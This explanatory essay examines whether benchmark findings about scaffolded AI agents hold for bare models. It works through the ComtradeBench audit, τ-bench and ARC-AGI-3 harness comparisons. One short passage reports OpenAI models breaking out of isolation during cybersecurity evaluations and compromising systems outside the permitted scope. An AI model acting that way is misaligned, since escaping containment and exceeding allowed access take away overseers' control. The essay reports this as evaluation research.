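# Do findings about scaffolded AI agents hold for bare language models and thin wrappers?

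## Models, scaffolds and thin wrappers

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Engineers now commonly use "AI agent" to mean a language model together with software that lets it act. The software gathers the model's inputs, carries out the actions the model proposes, records the results and calls the model again. The same model is often used both on its own and as part of an agent. A programmer can send it one prompt through an API, the channel by which one program makes requests of another, and read the reply. A coding product can run it many times on a folder of files. Researchers who study agents study the model inside such software, but Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that reports often present the resulting scores as properties of the model. Someone who uses the model through a plain API call then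 has to guess whether the finding applies.

### Harness and scaffold

The software around the model is called a "scaffold" or a "harness", and authors disagree about how the terms relate. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (its instructions, the tool descriptions, the rules for parsing its replies, and what it remembers between steps) and "harness" for the layer that calls the model, handles its tool calls and stops the run. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, also assign the loop that runs the model to the harness, but they include the translation of outputs into actions there and use "scaffold" for additional tools, memory and services. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the words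 as synonyms. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), who read the source code of eleven coding agents, treat them as near-synonyms in *Harness Engineering*. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* uses one word to explain the other. Gertler and colleagues considered separating what developers assemble beforehand from what executes it, but dropped the idea because the software keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents during a run.

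In testing, "harness" can also mean the software that wraps an agent to run it on tasks. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, uses the term for its own execution software. This kind of evaluation harness is different from an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act.

Here "scaffold" means all the software around the model that builds its inputs, gives it tools and memory, runs its control loop and checks its outputs. "Harness" appears only in proper names and in other people's phrases. "Model" means the trained language model at a stated reasoning setting, without that software, and a *scaffolded agent* is the model and scaffold together. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write the agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the software. They divide H into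 an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a state store and a checking layer. A *bare model* is called directly, with one prompt in and one response out, and has no tools, loop or stored memory. A *thin wrapper* is a product or script that adds only a little to a bare model, such as a system prompt, a chat history or a simple tool loop.

### One request in four configurations

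Suppose that the owner of a small firm wants a language model to "find the overdue invoices and email the customers".

With a single API call, the software sends that sentence to the model and returns the reply. The model has no access to the firm's accounts and no memory of earlier calls, and without a loop it stops after one reply. A useful reply would ask for the invoices or offer a reminder template. If the owner pastes the invoices and today's date into the prompt, the model can identify the late ones and draft the reminders, but a person still has to send them.

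A chat wrapper adds some text handling. It places a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, ahead of whatever the owner types. Here the prompt specifies the firm's name, its thirty-day payment terms and a polite tone for reminders. The wrapper also stores the conversation and sends it again with each new message, which is why the model seems to remember earlier messages. The owner can write "leave out Harlow, they paid yesterday" and get a revised list, though no email has gone out yet.

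A simple tool loop lets a model's text have effects outside the conversation. Suppose a developer describes two tools in the prompt, one that queries the accounts and one that sends an email. The model replies with a structured request for the accounts. The loop runs the query, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then requests an email to one customer, and the cycle continues until the model replies without a request or the loop reaches a limit. Guo and colleagues stress that the model only proposes each call, and the software has to validate it, dispatch it and bring back the result. The software can be very short. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, consists of roughly 100 lines of Python: a loop around a single command-line tool, one prompt template, a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and steps.

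A full agent adds more components around the loop. For the invoices, a planning component might split the job into matching payments to invoices, listing the late ones, writing the reminders and sending them. A long-term memory, stored outside the model, might supply the fact that one customer disputed its bill in March. Subagents, each with its own model and instructions, might check the bank records customer by customer and return only their conclusions. If the mail server times out, the scaffold retries, though it should first check whether the earlier message went through. A permission rule may hold every outgoing email until the owner approves it, and a verifier may compare the number of emails with the number of late invoices. Commercial products have many such components. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 typed tools in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and found that OpenAI's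 coding agent, Codex, has a pipeline that carries memory from one session to the next.

As the software grows, decisions can move from the model to the scaffold. In the single call, the model compares dates to decide which invoices are late. In the tool loop, a programmer may have written that comparison into the accounts query, so it returns only late invoices. This changes *decision ownership*, meaning whether the model or the scaffold makes a given decision that success depends on, even though the owner typed the same request and the customers receive the same emails.

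Thin wrappers and scaffolded agents differ in degree. Reid and colleagues would already call a simple tool loop an agent, since they distinguish agents from prompts and fixed workflows by the cycle of planning, acting and observing. Someone using a simple loop may therefore wonder whether findings from an elaborate product apply to it, just as someone using a single model call does.

### Four differences between a model and an agent

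Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, list inputs, outputs, continued interaction and internal processing as four respects in which a language model on its own differs from an agent that contains it. They use these differences to argue that a model's answers to a questionnaire are poor evidence about an agent's safety. The list applies equally well to inferences from an agent to a model.

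Inputs to a bare model are usually short and state the relevant facts. In a scaffold, the model has to find those facts in material from several sources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give two example prompts. In the first, the model reads that a company will retire and replace it tomorrow. In the second, it has to infer this from an email about a software update, which appears among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. A pasted list of due dates is like the first prompt, and a mailbox in which one customer mentions a cheque is like the second. Language models often change their answers after trivial changes of wording, so there is good reason to expect some change in behaviour when the input changes this much.

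A bare model outputs text. A scaffold turns that text into actions, and simple actions can add up to long sequences in which every step looks harmless. Tools also raise performance. In a result cited by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, Schick and colleagues found that a model with tools reached 27.3% accuracy on a dataset of temporal questions, while a comparable model without tools reached 3.9% and a larger one 0.8%.

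An agent that works over many steps can adjust to the results of its earlier actions. If an email bounces, for example, it can look for another address. But its mistakes can also accumulate. Models are generally less reliable over long exchanges than in single responses, perhaps partly because errors already in the transcript make further errors more likely. A single call has no earlier steps, so it has neither this advantage nor this problem.

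Internal processing covers how a scaffold's prompts steer the model's reasoning, for instance by asking for a plan, breaking up the task or bringing back stored notes. Yao and colleagues used a simple scaffold to raise the success rate on Game of 24, a mathematical reasoning puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%. Jiang and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on part of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. With their scaffold, 59.1% of its solutions beat the median human, compared with a baseline of 13.6%.

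These numbers show that a model can score far higher with a scaffold than without one. They do not separate the effects of the four differences, because a tool changes both what the model reads and what it can do. o1-preview dates from 2024, and developers have since trained more of the planning into the models, so the size of these gaps is not a reliable estimate for current systems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the general question open.

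### What a finding claims

A *model-level claim* is that a property belongs to the model and so should persist across scaffolds, for example "this model can tell from a list of dates which invoices are late". A *system-level claim* is about one combination of model and scaffold, such as "this model, in this invoicing product, emailed the right customers in 95 of 100 trials". *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes asking which model contributes more under a fixed harness from asking which product performs best end to end.

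It is easy to mistake a claim about a system for a claim about its model. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on SWE-Bench Mobile, a coding benchmark, in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and 12% in the commercial scaffold Cursor. On 50 tasks, that is about one success against six, so the sixfold ratio depends on a handful of tasks. The comparison also did not hold computing effort equal. Each figure can still stand as a claim about the model and scaffold together, but "Opus 4.5 solves 12% of SWE-Bench Mobile" omits the scaffold.

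Two kinds of validity bear on such claims. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that announces a successful booking at the end of its task. A grader that reads only the announcement measures what the agent reports, so a grader meant to measure booking has to check the database for the reservation. *External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds outside the conditions in which researchers obtained it. If an invoicing agent does well on tidy test accounts but badly on the firm's real mailbox, the test result has poor external validity. In that example, the situation changes but the scaffold stays the same. When someone applies a finding about an agent to a bare model, the scaffold changes too. Formal theories of external validity, which other sciences developed for applying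 results from one population to another, can help with such cases.

Findings about any of these systems can concern *capability*, what a system can do when it tries, or *propensity*, what it tends to do. A model may be able to explain how to build a bioweapon and still refuse to. Propensities can be very sensitive to the scaffold. Gertler and colleagues relay a case from OpenAI, whose models broke out of isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. OpenAI then built a test of how often its models compromise systems outside the permitted scope. In preliminary experiments, the measured rate could fall more than 100-fold when a production scaffold and system prompt replaced the research set-up. Such a fall need not involve any loss of skill. The 100-fold figure comes from the developer and from one evaluation, so it gives no general multiplier.

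### The inference from agent to baseline

A finding *transfers* when it still holds, within a stated margin, after someone changes or removes the scaffold. Call the bare model or thin wrapper to which a reader wants to apply the finding the *baseline deployment*. The reasoning, which people seldom spell out, then runs as follows:

1. A scaffolded agent showed property P.
2. P was due to the model.
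3. What the model contributed does not need the parts of the scaffold that the baseline deployment lacks.
4. So the baseline deployment will show P.

An experiment on the agent establishes step 1 and, taken alone, nothing more.

Premise 2 is false when the scaffold made the decision that mattered, as with the accounts query that returns only late invoices. It can also be false in less visible ways. Zhu and colleagues describe a model that writes a tool call with a stray comma. A strict parser records a failure, while a permissive one repairs the call and the run succeeds. They also describe how a model may solve a long task when the scaffold retrieves old observations on demand, but fail the same task when the scaffold cuts off the oldest text. The scaffold can therefore be responsible for a failure as easily as for a success.

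Zhu and colleagues call this an identification problem, and propose that evaluators hold the scaffold and the environment fixed while they vary the model. This is a sensible way to learn which model contributes more, but it supports less than premise 2 may suggest. If two models score 60% and 40% in one scaffold, the models account for the 20-point gap in that scaffold, but the experiment doesn't show how much of either score would remain without the scaffold. The gap may also change outside that scaffold, because a scaffold can help one model more than another. With such a *model–scaffold interaction*, we can't assign a fixed share of the result to the model.

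Premise 3 can fail even when the model supplied all the skill. Suppose that an email bounces, and the model reads the error, searches the old correspondence and finds the customer's new address. No programmer wrote that step, so premise 2 holds. In a single call, however, no email bounces and there is no correspondence to search, so the model cannot use that skill. The property may not even make sense for a bare model. A bare model cannot email the right customers, so at most a related property could carry over, such as drafting the right reminders. An *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what changes, tests premise 3 more directly than any comparison of models in a fixed scaffold.

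Developments in training partly support this premise and partly weaken it. According to Guo and colleagues, developers increasingly train planning, tool use, verification and recovery into the model's parameters, which makes it more plausible that a model can do without a scaffold's planning prompts. This training doesn't, however, give the model access to outside resources such as a mailbox. Gertler and colleagues note that developers also train models together with particular scaffolds. A habit a model learned in one scaffold may therefore depend on that scaffold's tools and formats.

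If either premise is false, this argument no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. A bare model with the invoices pasted into its prompt might identify the late ones more reliably than the agent did, because its context would not contain a long transcript of earlier errors.

### A bare model is also a configuration

Even when the user adds no scaffold, a call reaches the model through some software. Open-weight models come with a chat template, a short program that converts the caller's messages into the model's text format. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, the template in *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes* includes an identity line and the current date, and sets reasoning effort to "medium" if the caller gives no value. OpenAI's library for the format also has fields for reasoning effort and a start date in the system message. For hosted models,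 OpenAI's API reference lists seven levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports every level.

Providers may add text that callers do not see. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" through the API and got the correct date back. When he added his own system prompt asking for French, the date came back in French, so his prompt had evidently not replaced whatever supplied the date. This matters for the invoices because a model without today's date cannot tell which of them are overdue. Someone testing GPT-5 on them might credit the bare model with a success that depended on a line from the provider.

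Zhu and colleagues add that a prompt that works through OpenAI's own API may fail under the content policy of Microsoft's Azure service, and that the same weights can behave differently under different inference engines, the programs that run a model on its hardware. They consider engine differences largely tolerable in single responses but more serious in agents, where a small divergence can lead to a different tool call and then a different course of events. A description of a baseline deployment therefore has to include the provider or engine, the reasoning setting and the template, as well as the model's name. The provider can change some of these at will, and a caller may learn of the change only through probing like Willison's.

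## A data-extraction benchmark where the scaffold did the work

In the invoicing example, a programmer could move a decision from the model to the scaffold by writing the date comparison into the accounts query. Similarly, the scaffold did most of the work in the first version of *ComtradeBench*, a benchmark that Yonghong Zhang and colleagues released in 2026 to test how reliably language models extract records from a faulty data service. The developers later noticed this, returned the work to the models and, in a September 2026 audit, measured what changed. Their results bear on premise 2 of the inference from agent to baseline, that the agent's success was due to the model.

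### The task and the first results

The data service imitates an online source of trade statistics. A program generates the records from a random seed, so the developers know the right answer to every task. The agent has three tools. One returns the instructions and the number of requests the agent may make, one fetches a page of records, and one submits the finished set.

The ten tasks differ mainly in what goes wrong. In some, records appear twice, or summary rows that would inflate any total are mixed in with the ordinary ones. The service may also return an error, such as code 429 (too many requests), and an agent that doesn't retry loses that page. The eighth task combines such errors with duplicates, and in the ninth the faults become more frequent as the agent progresses.

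On the first leaderboard, Moonshot's Kimi and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each averaged 97.5 out of 100, and the *ComtradeBench* project page lists identical scores for them on every task. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, came next at 97.2. A fixed script with no language model scored 96.8, ahead of GPT-5 at 93.2 and Llama 3.3 70B at 89.3.

The developers at first took the script's score as a sign that the tasks were well calibrated, and the tie as a sign that the best models had reached the top of the scale. But they had mentioned in their release post that the software loop already retried failed requests mechanically, which suggested a simpler explanation. The audit found that the scaffold also removed the duplicates, dropped the summary rows, wrote out the cleaned records and submitted them. On the duplicates task, it submitted byte-identical files for seven models from three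 providers on each of five random seeds.

Models still differed on the ninth task, where GPT-5 scored only 75.7 and Llama's scores ranged from 18.7 to 97.5 across runs. The developers first attributed GPT-5's result to a difference between models that execute and models that deliberate. They now attribute it to the scaffold, the use of a single seed, and a slow reasoning model reaching the step limit. So a model could still do badly in this set-up, but the set-up didn't test whether it could clean the data.

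### A scorer that graded form

The scorer was also faulty. It checked a submission's format and the accompanying description, but never compared the values with the true ones. It awarded points under six headings, and the largest, correctness, was supposed to reward complete records with the right values. The developers tested it with three prepared submissions for a task with 2,345 records. On a scale from 0 to 1, an empty file with tidy paperwork scored 0.648, and the correct records scored 0.987. A file of 2,345 invented records, with plausible values and made-up identifiers, also scored 0.987, including full marks for correctness.

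The replacement scorer makes that comparison. It computes F1, which combines precision P, the share of submitted records that are right, with recall R, the share of true records that the agent submitted:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that submits only correct records but misses a third of them has P = 1 and R = 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.8. The invented file scores 0 and the correct file scores 1.

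This flaw also affected a preregistered experiment. The developers had predicted that faults of growing intensity would do more harm than constant faults with the same average intensity. Under the old scorer, GPT-5's results confirmed the prediction by a small margin (0.011, p = 0.034). On the same runs, F1 was practically the same for both kinds of fault, so the apparent confirmation came from parts of the score unrelated to the data.

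### Three levels of decision ownership

The developers describe their scaffolds by how many decisions each leaves to the model:

- **L0** is the original scaffold, which retries, removes duplicates, drops summary rows, writes out the records and submits them.
- **L1** leaves the model one decision. When a request fails, the model chooses whether to retry it or skip the page.
- **L2** leaves all five of L0's jobs to the model.

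L2 keeps a simple tool loop, so it corresponds roughly to a thin wrapper. A bare model could not fetch a single page.

A score is evidence about a model only if the model makes all the decisions that the benchmark's developers say they are measuring (D_claimed ⊆ D_model). For example, the developers describe the eighth task as retrying and removing duplicates at the same time, so D_claimed = {retry, remove duplicates}. At L0, D_model is empty, so the condition fails. At L1, D_model = {retry}, so it still fails, and even a perfect score would not be evidence of how the model handles duplicates. At L2, the model makes both decisions, so the condition holds.

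The audit also requires the choice to be live, meaning that models sometimes choose differently and that the choice affects the result. The L1 experiment did not meet this requirement. In 120 runs with three models, no model skipped a page, and all three retrieved about 83% of the records. The decision was formally the model's, but a line of code that always retried would have done the same.

Even when the condition holds, a low score can be hard to interpret. At L2 the model also has to write out and submit the records, and it may fail at that step after handling the errors and duplicates correctly.

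### The 2×2 experiment

To separate the two faults, the developers ran seven models on the duplicates task with the old scaffold and with the L2 scaffold, five runs each, and graded every run with both scorers.

| Scaffold and model | Old scorer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| L0, each of the seven models | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| L2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| L2, Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| L2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
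| L2, GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| L2, GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| L2, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| L2, GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

If only the scorer is replaced, all seven models still tie, at 1.000 instead of 0.987, because the scaffold submitted the same correct file for each. Replacing only the scaffold produces different submissions, but the old scorer scores them incorrectly. It gives Llama 0.523 for submissions without a single correct record, and it puts Sonnet well above GPT-5 although both were perfect. The scores match what the models did only when both the scorer and the scaffold are replaced.

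The F1 scores at L0 and L2 also test transfer directly, because only the scaffold changes while the task and scorer stay the same. The claim that the agent returns the right records remained true at L2 for four of the seven models, but became false or unreliable for the other three. The L0 results did not show which models would fall into which group. This is one task with five runs per cell, so GPT-4o's 0.400 means two successes in five. The difference between the models that always succeeded and the two that never did is much less likely to be due to chance.

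### The spread after both repairs

The developers then ran eight models at L2 on five tasks, with ten seeds per task, and scored them by F1. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.974, followed by Sonnet 4.6 at 0.943, GPT-5 at 0.930 and Haiku 4.5 at 0.924. GPT-4o reached 0.805 and GPT-4o-mini about 0.61. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.000 on every run. Qwen had come within 0.3 points of the leaders on the first leaderboard, though that leaderboard used a different scale and covered all ten tasks.

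Most of this spread comes from older models. The four that scored below 0.9 all date from 2024, while the four newer ones are within 0.05 of one another. The newer models also differ in reliability, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 failed completely on one of its ten runs of the task with mixed faults, while Haiku, with nearly the same average, never scored below 0.787.

L2 partly tests mechanical copying, because the model has to type out every cleaned record in one submission, at about 54 tokens (word fragments) per record. A task with 750 records needs roughly 40,000 tokens, but the developers allowed 6,000, or 12,000 for reasoning models, so no model could do well. The best score was 0.127, and the developers left that task out of the averages. The five tasks they kept have at most 60 records, which fit within the limit, but Llama still failed. It had fetched about 83% of the records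 at L1, but at L2 it submitted an empty file. This happened with two providers that served it at different numerical precision, so the serving software is probably not the cause. Its zero is therefore a good reason to be wary of putting Llama in a simple loop and having it type out the results, but it is poor evidence on whether Llama can spot duplicates in a list pasted into a prompt. Letting models submit only record identifiers would separate copying from spotting duplicates, and the developers have left that for future work. An ablation that returned one decision at a time to the model would also help.

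GPT-4o's score on the duplicates task depended entirely on how it responded to a misleading error message, not on its ability to remove duplicates. The developers reran it 30 times on the task, and it succeeded 14 times. Every run began with a request for page 0, although the numbering starts at 1. The service rejected the request with a message that invited a retry, as it did for temporary faults. In the 14 successful runs, the model eventually tried page 1 and then removed the duplicates perfectly. In the other 16, it repeated the same request until it gave up, and submitted an empty file with an honest note that it could not fetch the data.

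### A check on τ-bench

All of this evidence comes from a stylised benchmark with synthetic records and one kind of work, audited by the people who built it. They had little reason to invent faults in their own benchmark, but they were also presenting a new audit method, and a dramatic example would help them promote it. It therefore matters that they also took a case from an outside benchmark, τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's rules.

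τ-bench comes with four scaffolds. The developers ran three models in each of them on the same 15 retail tasks, with one trial per task. They report average rewards, which convert to the following numbers of tasks solved out of 15:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot (adds worked examples) | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act (actions without written reasoning) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
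| ReAct (reasoning before each action) | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The largest shift is GPT-4o's fall from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks. GPT-4o ties with Sonnet under Act and finishes last under ReAct, but only by one task. None of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffold were statistically significant. When the developers repeated the Sonnet run with the tool-calling scaffold and changed nothing, the result went from 11 to 13 tasks, so chance alone can move a score by half of the largest shift. ReAct came last for all three models, which deserves some weight. But the changes in ranking are too small to rely on, and working out how much of the variation comes from models and how much from scaffolds would take many more tasks and repeated trials.

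The developers also checked τ-bench's scorer, which compares the final state of the customer database with the expected one. It accepted a successful run and rejected copies of that run in which they had corrupted a database entry or the answer to the customer. The scorer is much better than ComtradeBench's original, but it also makes errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, because some tasks should leave the database unchanged. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), other researchers found dozens of invalid tasks, which are corrected in a revised version called τ-bench Verified.

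In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 112 retail runs from the successor, τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with the scorer on 11 runs. The scorer had wrongly failed eight of these and wrongly passed three. In one of those three, a customer wanted to return two orders and the agent simply transferred the customer to a human. At a similar error rate, one or two of every 15 verdicts in the scaffold comparison would be wrong, which is more than the gap between most of the models.

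### Validity cards and relabelled scores

The audit summarises each benchmark on a *validity card*, which marks each check as "pass", "fail" or "not probed". These results determine the strongest claim that a score can support, and a check that has not been run never counts as a pass. A claim about model capability requires a scorer that separates good work from bad, a model that makes the relevant decisions, and runs that others can reproduce exactly. If the scorer passes but the model does not make those decisions, the score supports only a claim about the whole system. If the scorer grades form, as ComtradeBench's did, the score shows only that the system reports its work in the expected way.

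The rules are sensible, but the evidence behind some of the marks is limited. τ-bench fails on decision ownership because its scores differed by up to 0.267 between scaffolds, the four-task difference above. The developers did not identify any decisions that τ-bench's scaffolds make for the model, or give any back to it, so "not probed" would have been a more cautious mark. Similarly, τ-bench's scorer passed because it caught the corruptions the developers tried, so a pass is consistent with the errors that Vaghasiya and colleagues found.

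The cards help show how far the ComtradeBench result extends. The developers surveyed nine benchmarks and found that only their own scorer graded form alone. They classified five of the nine from source code without running the scorers. They moved decisions from the scaffold to the model only on ComtradeBench, so it remains unknown how often scaffolds take over decisions in other benchmarks.

A simpler repair than rebuilding the scaffold is to keep L0 and call its score a system-level result. A firm that wants clean trade data has no reason to make a model remove duplicates if ordinary code does it reliably. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a separate group, accept that improvements to the scaffold are real gains for a deployed agent. They object to reading such scores as rankings of models. They propose that every score come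 with a "harness card" listing the scaffold's tools, memory, retry rules and checks, among other things. Unlike a validity card, it describes the set-up and leaves the reader to judge what follows from it.

Relabelling is a legitimate repair for the scaffold problem. For L0, it would give the true and useful statement that the system returned the right records on the duplicates task whichever of the seven models it used. A buyer could then choose the cheapest model, or try the script. However, relabelling does not fix the scorer. A firm buying the whole system needs to know whether the records it returns are real, and the original score of 0.987 could not show that.

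## ARC-AGI-3: the same model scored with two ways of keeping context

ComtradeBench's scaffold made decisions that its developers had credited to the models, but in both official set-ups for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, the model chooses every move. The set-ups differ in how much of its earlier work the model can use. On the same games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. Neither set-up contains any knowledge of the games, so premise 2 of the inference from agent to baseline, that the success was due to the model, looks fairly safe here. Premise 3, that the model's contribution does not need the parts of the scaffold that the baseline deployment lacks, is in doubt.

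### The games and the score

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, built ARC-AGI-3 to test how an agent learns in unfamiliar surroundings. Each game is turn-based and comes without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and seeing what changes on a grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games.

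The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on which levels a player completes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A player that finishes every level but takes far more actions than the baseline therefore scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

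ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games. For its leaderboard, ARC Prize uses a separate "semi-private" set, which it shows to model providers only under agreements not to retain the data. The two sets differ in difficulty, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### What each harness keeps between moves

According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the official software accepts one action per model response and then calls the model again with the result. Even the minimal set-up is therefore a loop, close to a thin wrapper, whereas a bare model could make only one move.

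Suppose a model has reached its fortieth move. It has reasoned before each reply, in text that the provider hides from the caller, and has concluded that the blue tile rotates the board.

In the *Standard harness*, the next turn goes like this:

1. The software sends the current grid, a record of past moves, and any notes that the model chose to save.
2. The model reasons privately, then replies with an action and perhaps another note.
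3. The software carries out the action and keeps the visible reply. The private reasoning is lost.

If the model never wrote down what the blue tile does, it has to work that out again from the record. In the version that OpenAI examined in July 2026, the software discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the record could disappear too. Astra's notes were very dense. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for three ordered changes to two of a game's mechanisms.

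The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features the provider built for its own models. It passes the hidden reasoning back with each request, in a form the caller cannot read. In OpenAI's interface, a developer does this by sending the ID of the previous response. When the conversation grows too long, *compaction* replaces it with a summary, whereas the Standard version cuts off the oldest part.

In the Standard harness, the model decides what to remember. The Provider Adapter moves that decision to the scaffold, because the provider's software keeps the reasoning by default. The Standard score therefore reflects both skill at the games and skill at taking notes, while note-taking affects the adapter score much less.

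### GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings changed

OpenAI investigated the harness because an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. Its researchers read the attempts and saw that the model reasoned at length about each action and reinterpreted the game every time. They then rebuilt the set-up on OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first.

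OpenAI's explanation is that a model that retains its conclusions spends less effort recovering them and can follow a strategy for longer. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, reports a result from a different field that fits this explanation. An agent under aggressive context compression listed files more than four times as often as one with long retention, because it was rebuilding context that the software had discarded, and it received the lowest score for its working process.

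The experiment has some limitations. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed. It also set its limit at 175,000 tokens, while the official limit was in characters. OpenAI argues that this makes little difference because most of the text is grids, which use about one token per character. OpenAI was also testing its own product, on games that anyone can download.

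### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize ran the comparison itself, on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
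| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each harness's best result, and they came from runs at different effort levels. When both harnesses run at "max" effort, the difference is 35.9 points. At "low" effort, it is 80.5 points.

ARC Prize bases each published score on a single run, so small differences are hard to interpret. The adapter's 99.9% at "high" may not be a real improvement on its 98.6% at "max", and in the Standard harness "none" unexpectedly scored twice as much as "low". The adapter's advantage over the Standard harness is clearer, because it appears at all six levels and is far larger than the differences between neighbouring rows.

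The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. ARC Prize found that, on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.66 times faster. These combinations include both public and semi-private games but exclude games that Astra solved in only one harness, so the comparison covers the easier part of the benchmark.

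The run with no reasoning effort attracted attention because its 96.7% beats the best Standard score by 34 points. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, took this to mean that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning setting, which was true on these games. Reasoning may still be useful to Astra, since the adapter scores are so close to 100% that extra effort could hardly improve them, and a model with the setting at "none" can still work things out in its visible replies. It is also unclear why the adapter added 61.5 points at this setting, where there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. Either compaction and the fuller history produced most of the gain, or the model carried over more reasoning than the setting's name suggests. ARC Prize did not test compaction and preserved reasoning separately, and an ablation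 at this level of effort would be an inexpensive way to find out.

A second finding also depends on the harness. ARC Prize states in its summary that GPT-6 Astra surpasses the human baseline in action efficiency, which reads as a claim about the model alone. But the supporting figures come from the Provider Adapter at "max", where Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize is more careful in attributing results from a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers. It describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It would also make sense to describe the adapter results as the combined performance of the model and its context software.

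### A comparison that changes two things at once

When OpenAI launched Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% score with Sol's 7.8%. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it. The scores came from different models and different harnesses, so the 92.1-point gap can't be attributed to the new model alone.

Three of the four combinations have a score on the semi-private games: 7.8% for Sol in the Standard harness, 62.7% for Astra in the same harness, and 99.9% for Astra in the adapter. Going from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness adds 54.9 points, and moving Astra to the adapter adds another 37.2. If the model and harness interact, the size of each gain depends on which is changed first, so they can't be read as separate model and harness effects. OpenAI's 38.3% can't supply the missing score for Sol in the adapter because it comes from the public games. The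 published results do support comparing the two models in the Standard harness, where going from 7.8% to 62.7% is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI's July result was easy to misread in a similar way. The Decoder, an AI news site, covered it under a headline about Sol beating Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's official score was 30.2%, while Sol's 38.3% came from a different harness and a different set of games.

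By November 2026, scores had clustered near 100%, with ARC Prize's *Results* listing 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Ranking these models, or comparing them with Astra, requires knowing which harness produced each score.

### Which configuration is neutral?

OpenAI argues that a benchmark with the two settings off understates the performance customers will get. It trains its models to reason before each reply or tool call with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Discarding that reasoning puts a model in a situation its training did not prepare it for. The settings contain nothing about the games, and any API customer can switch them on. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs confirmed that the settings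 make a large difference.

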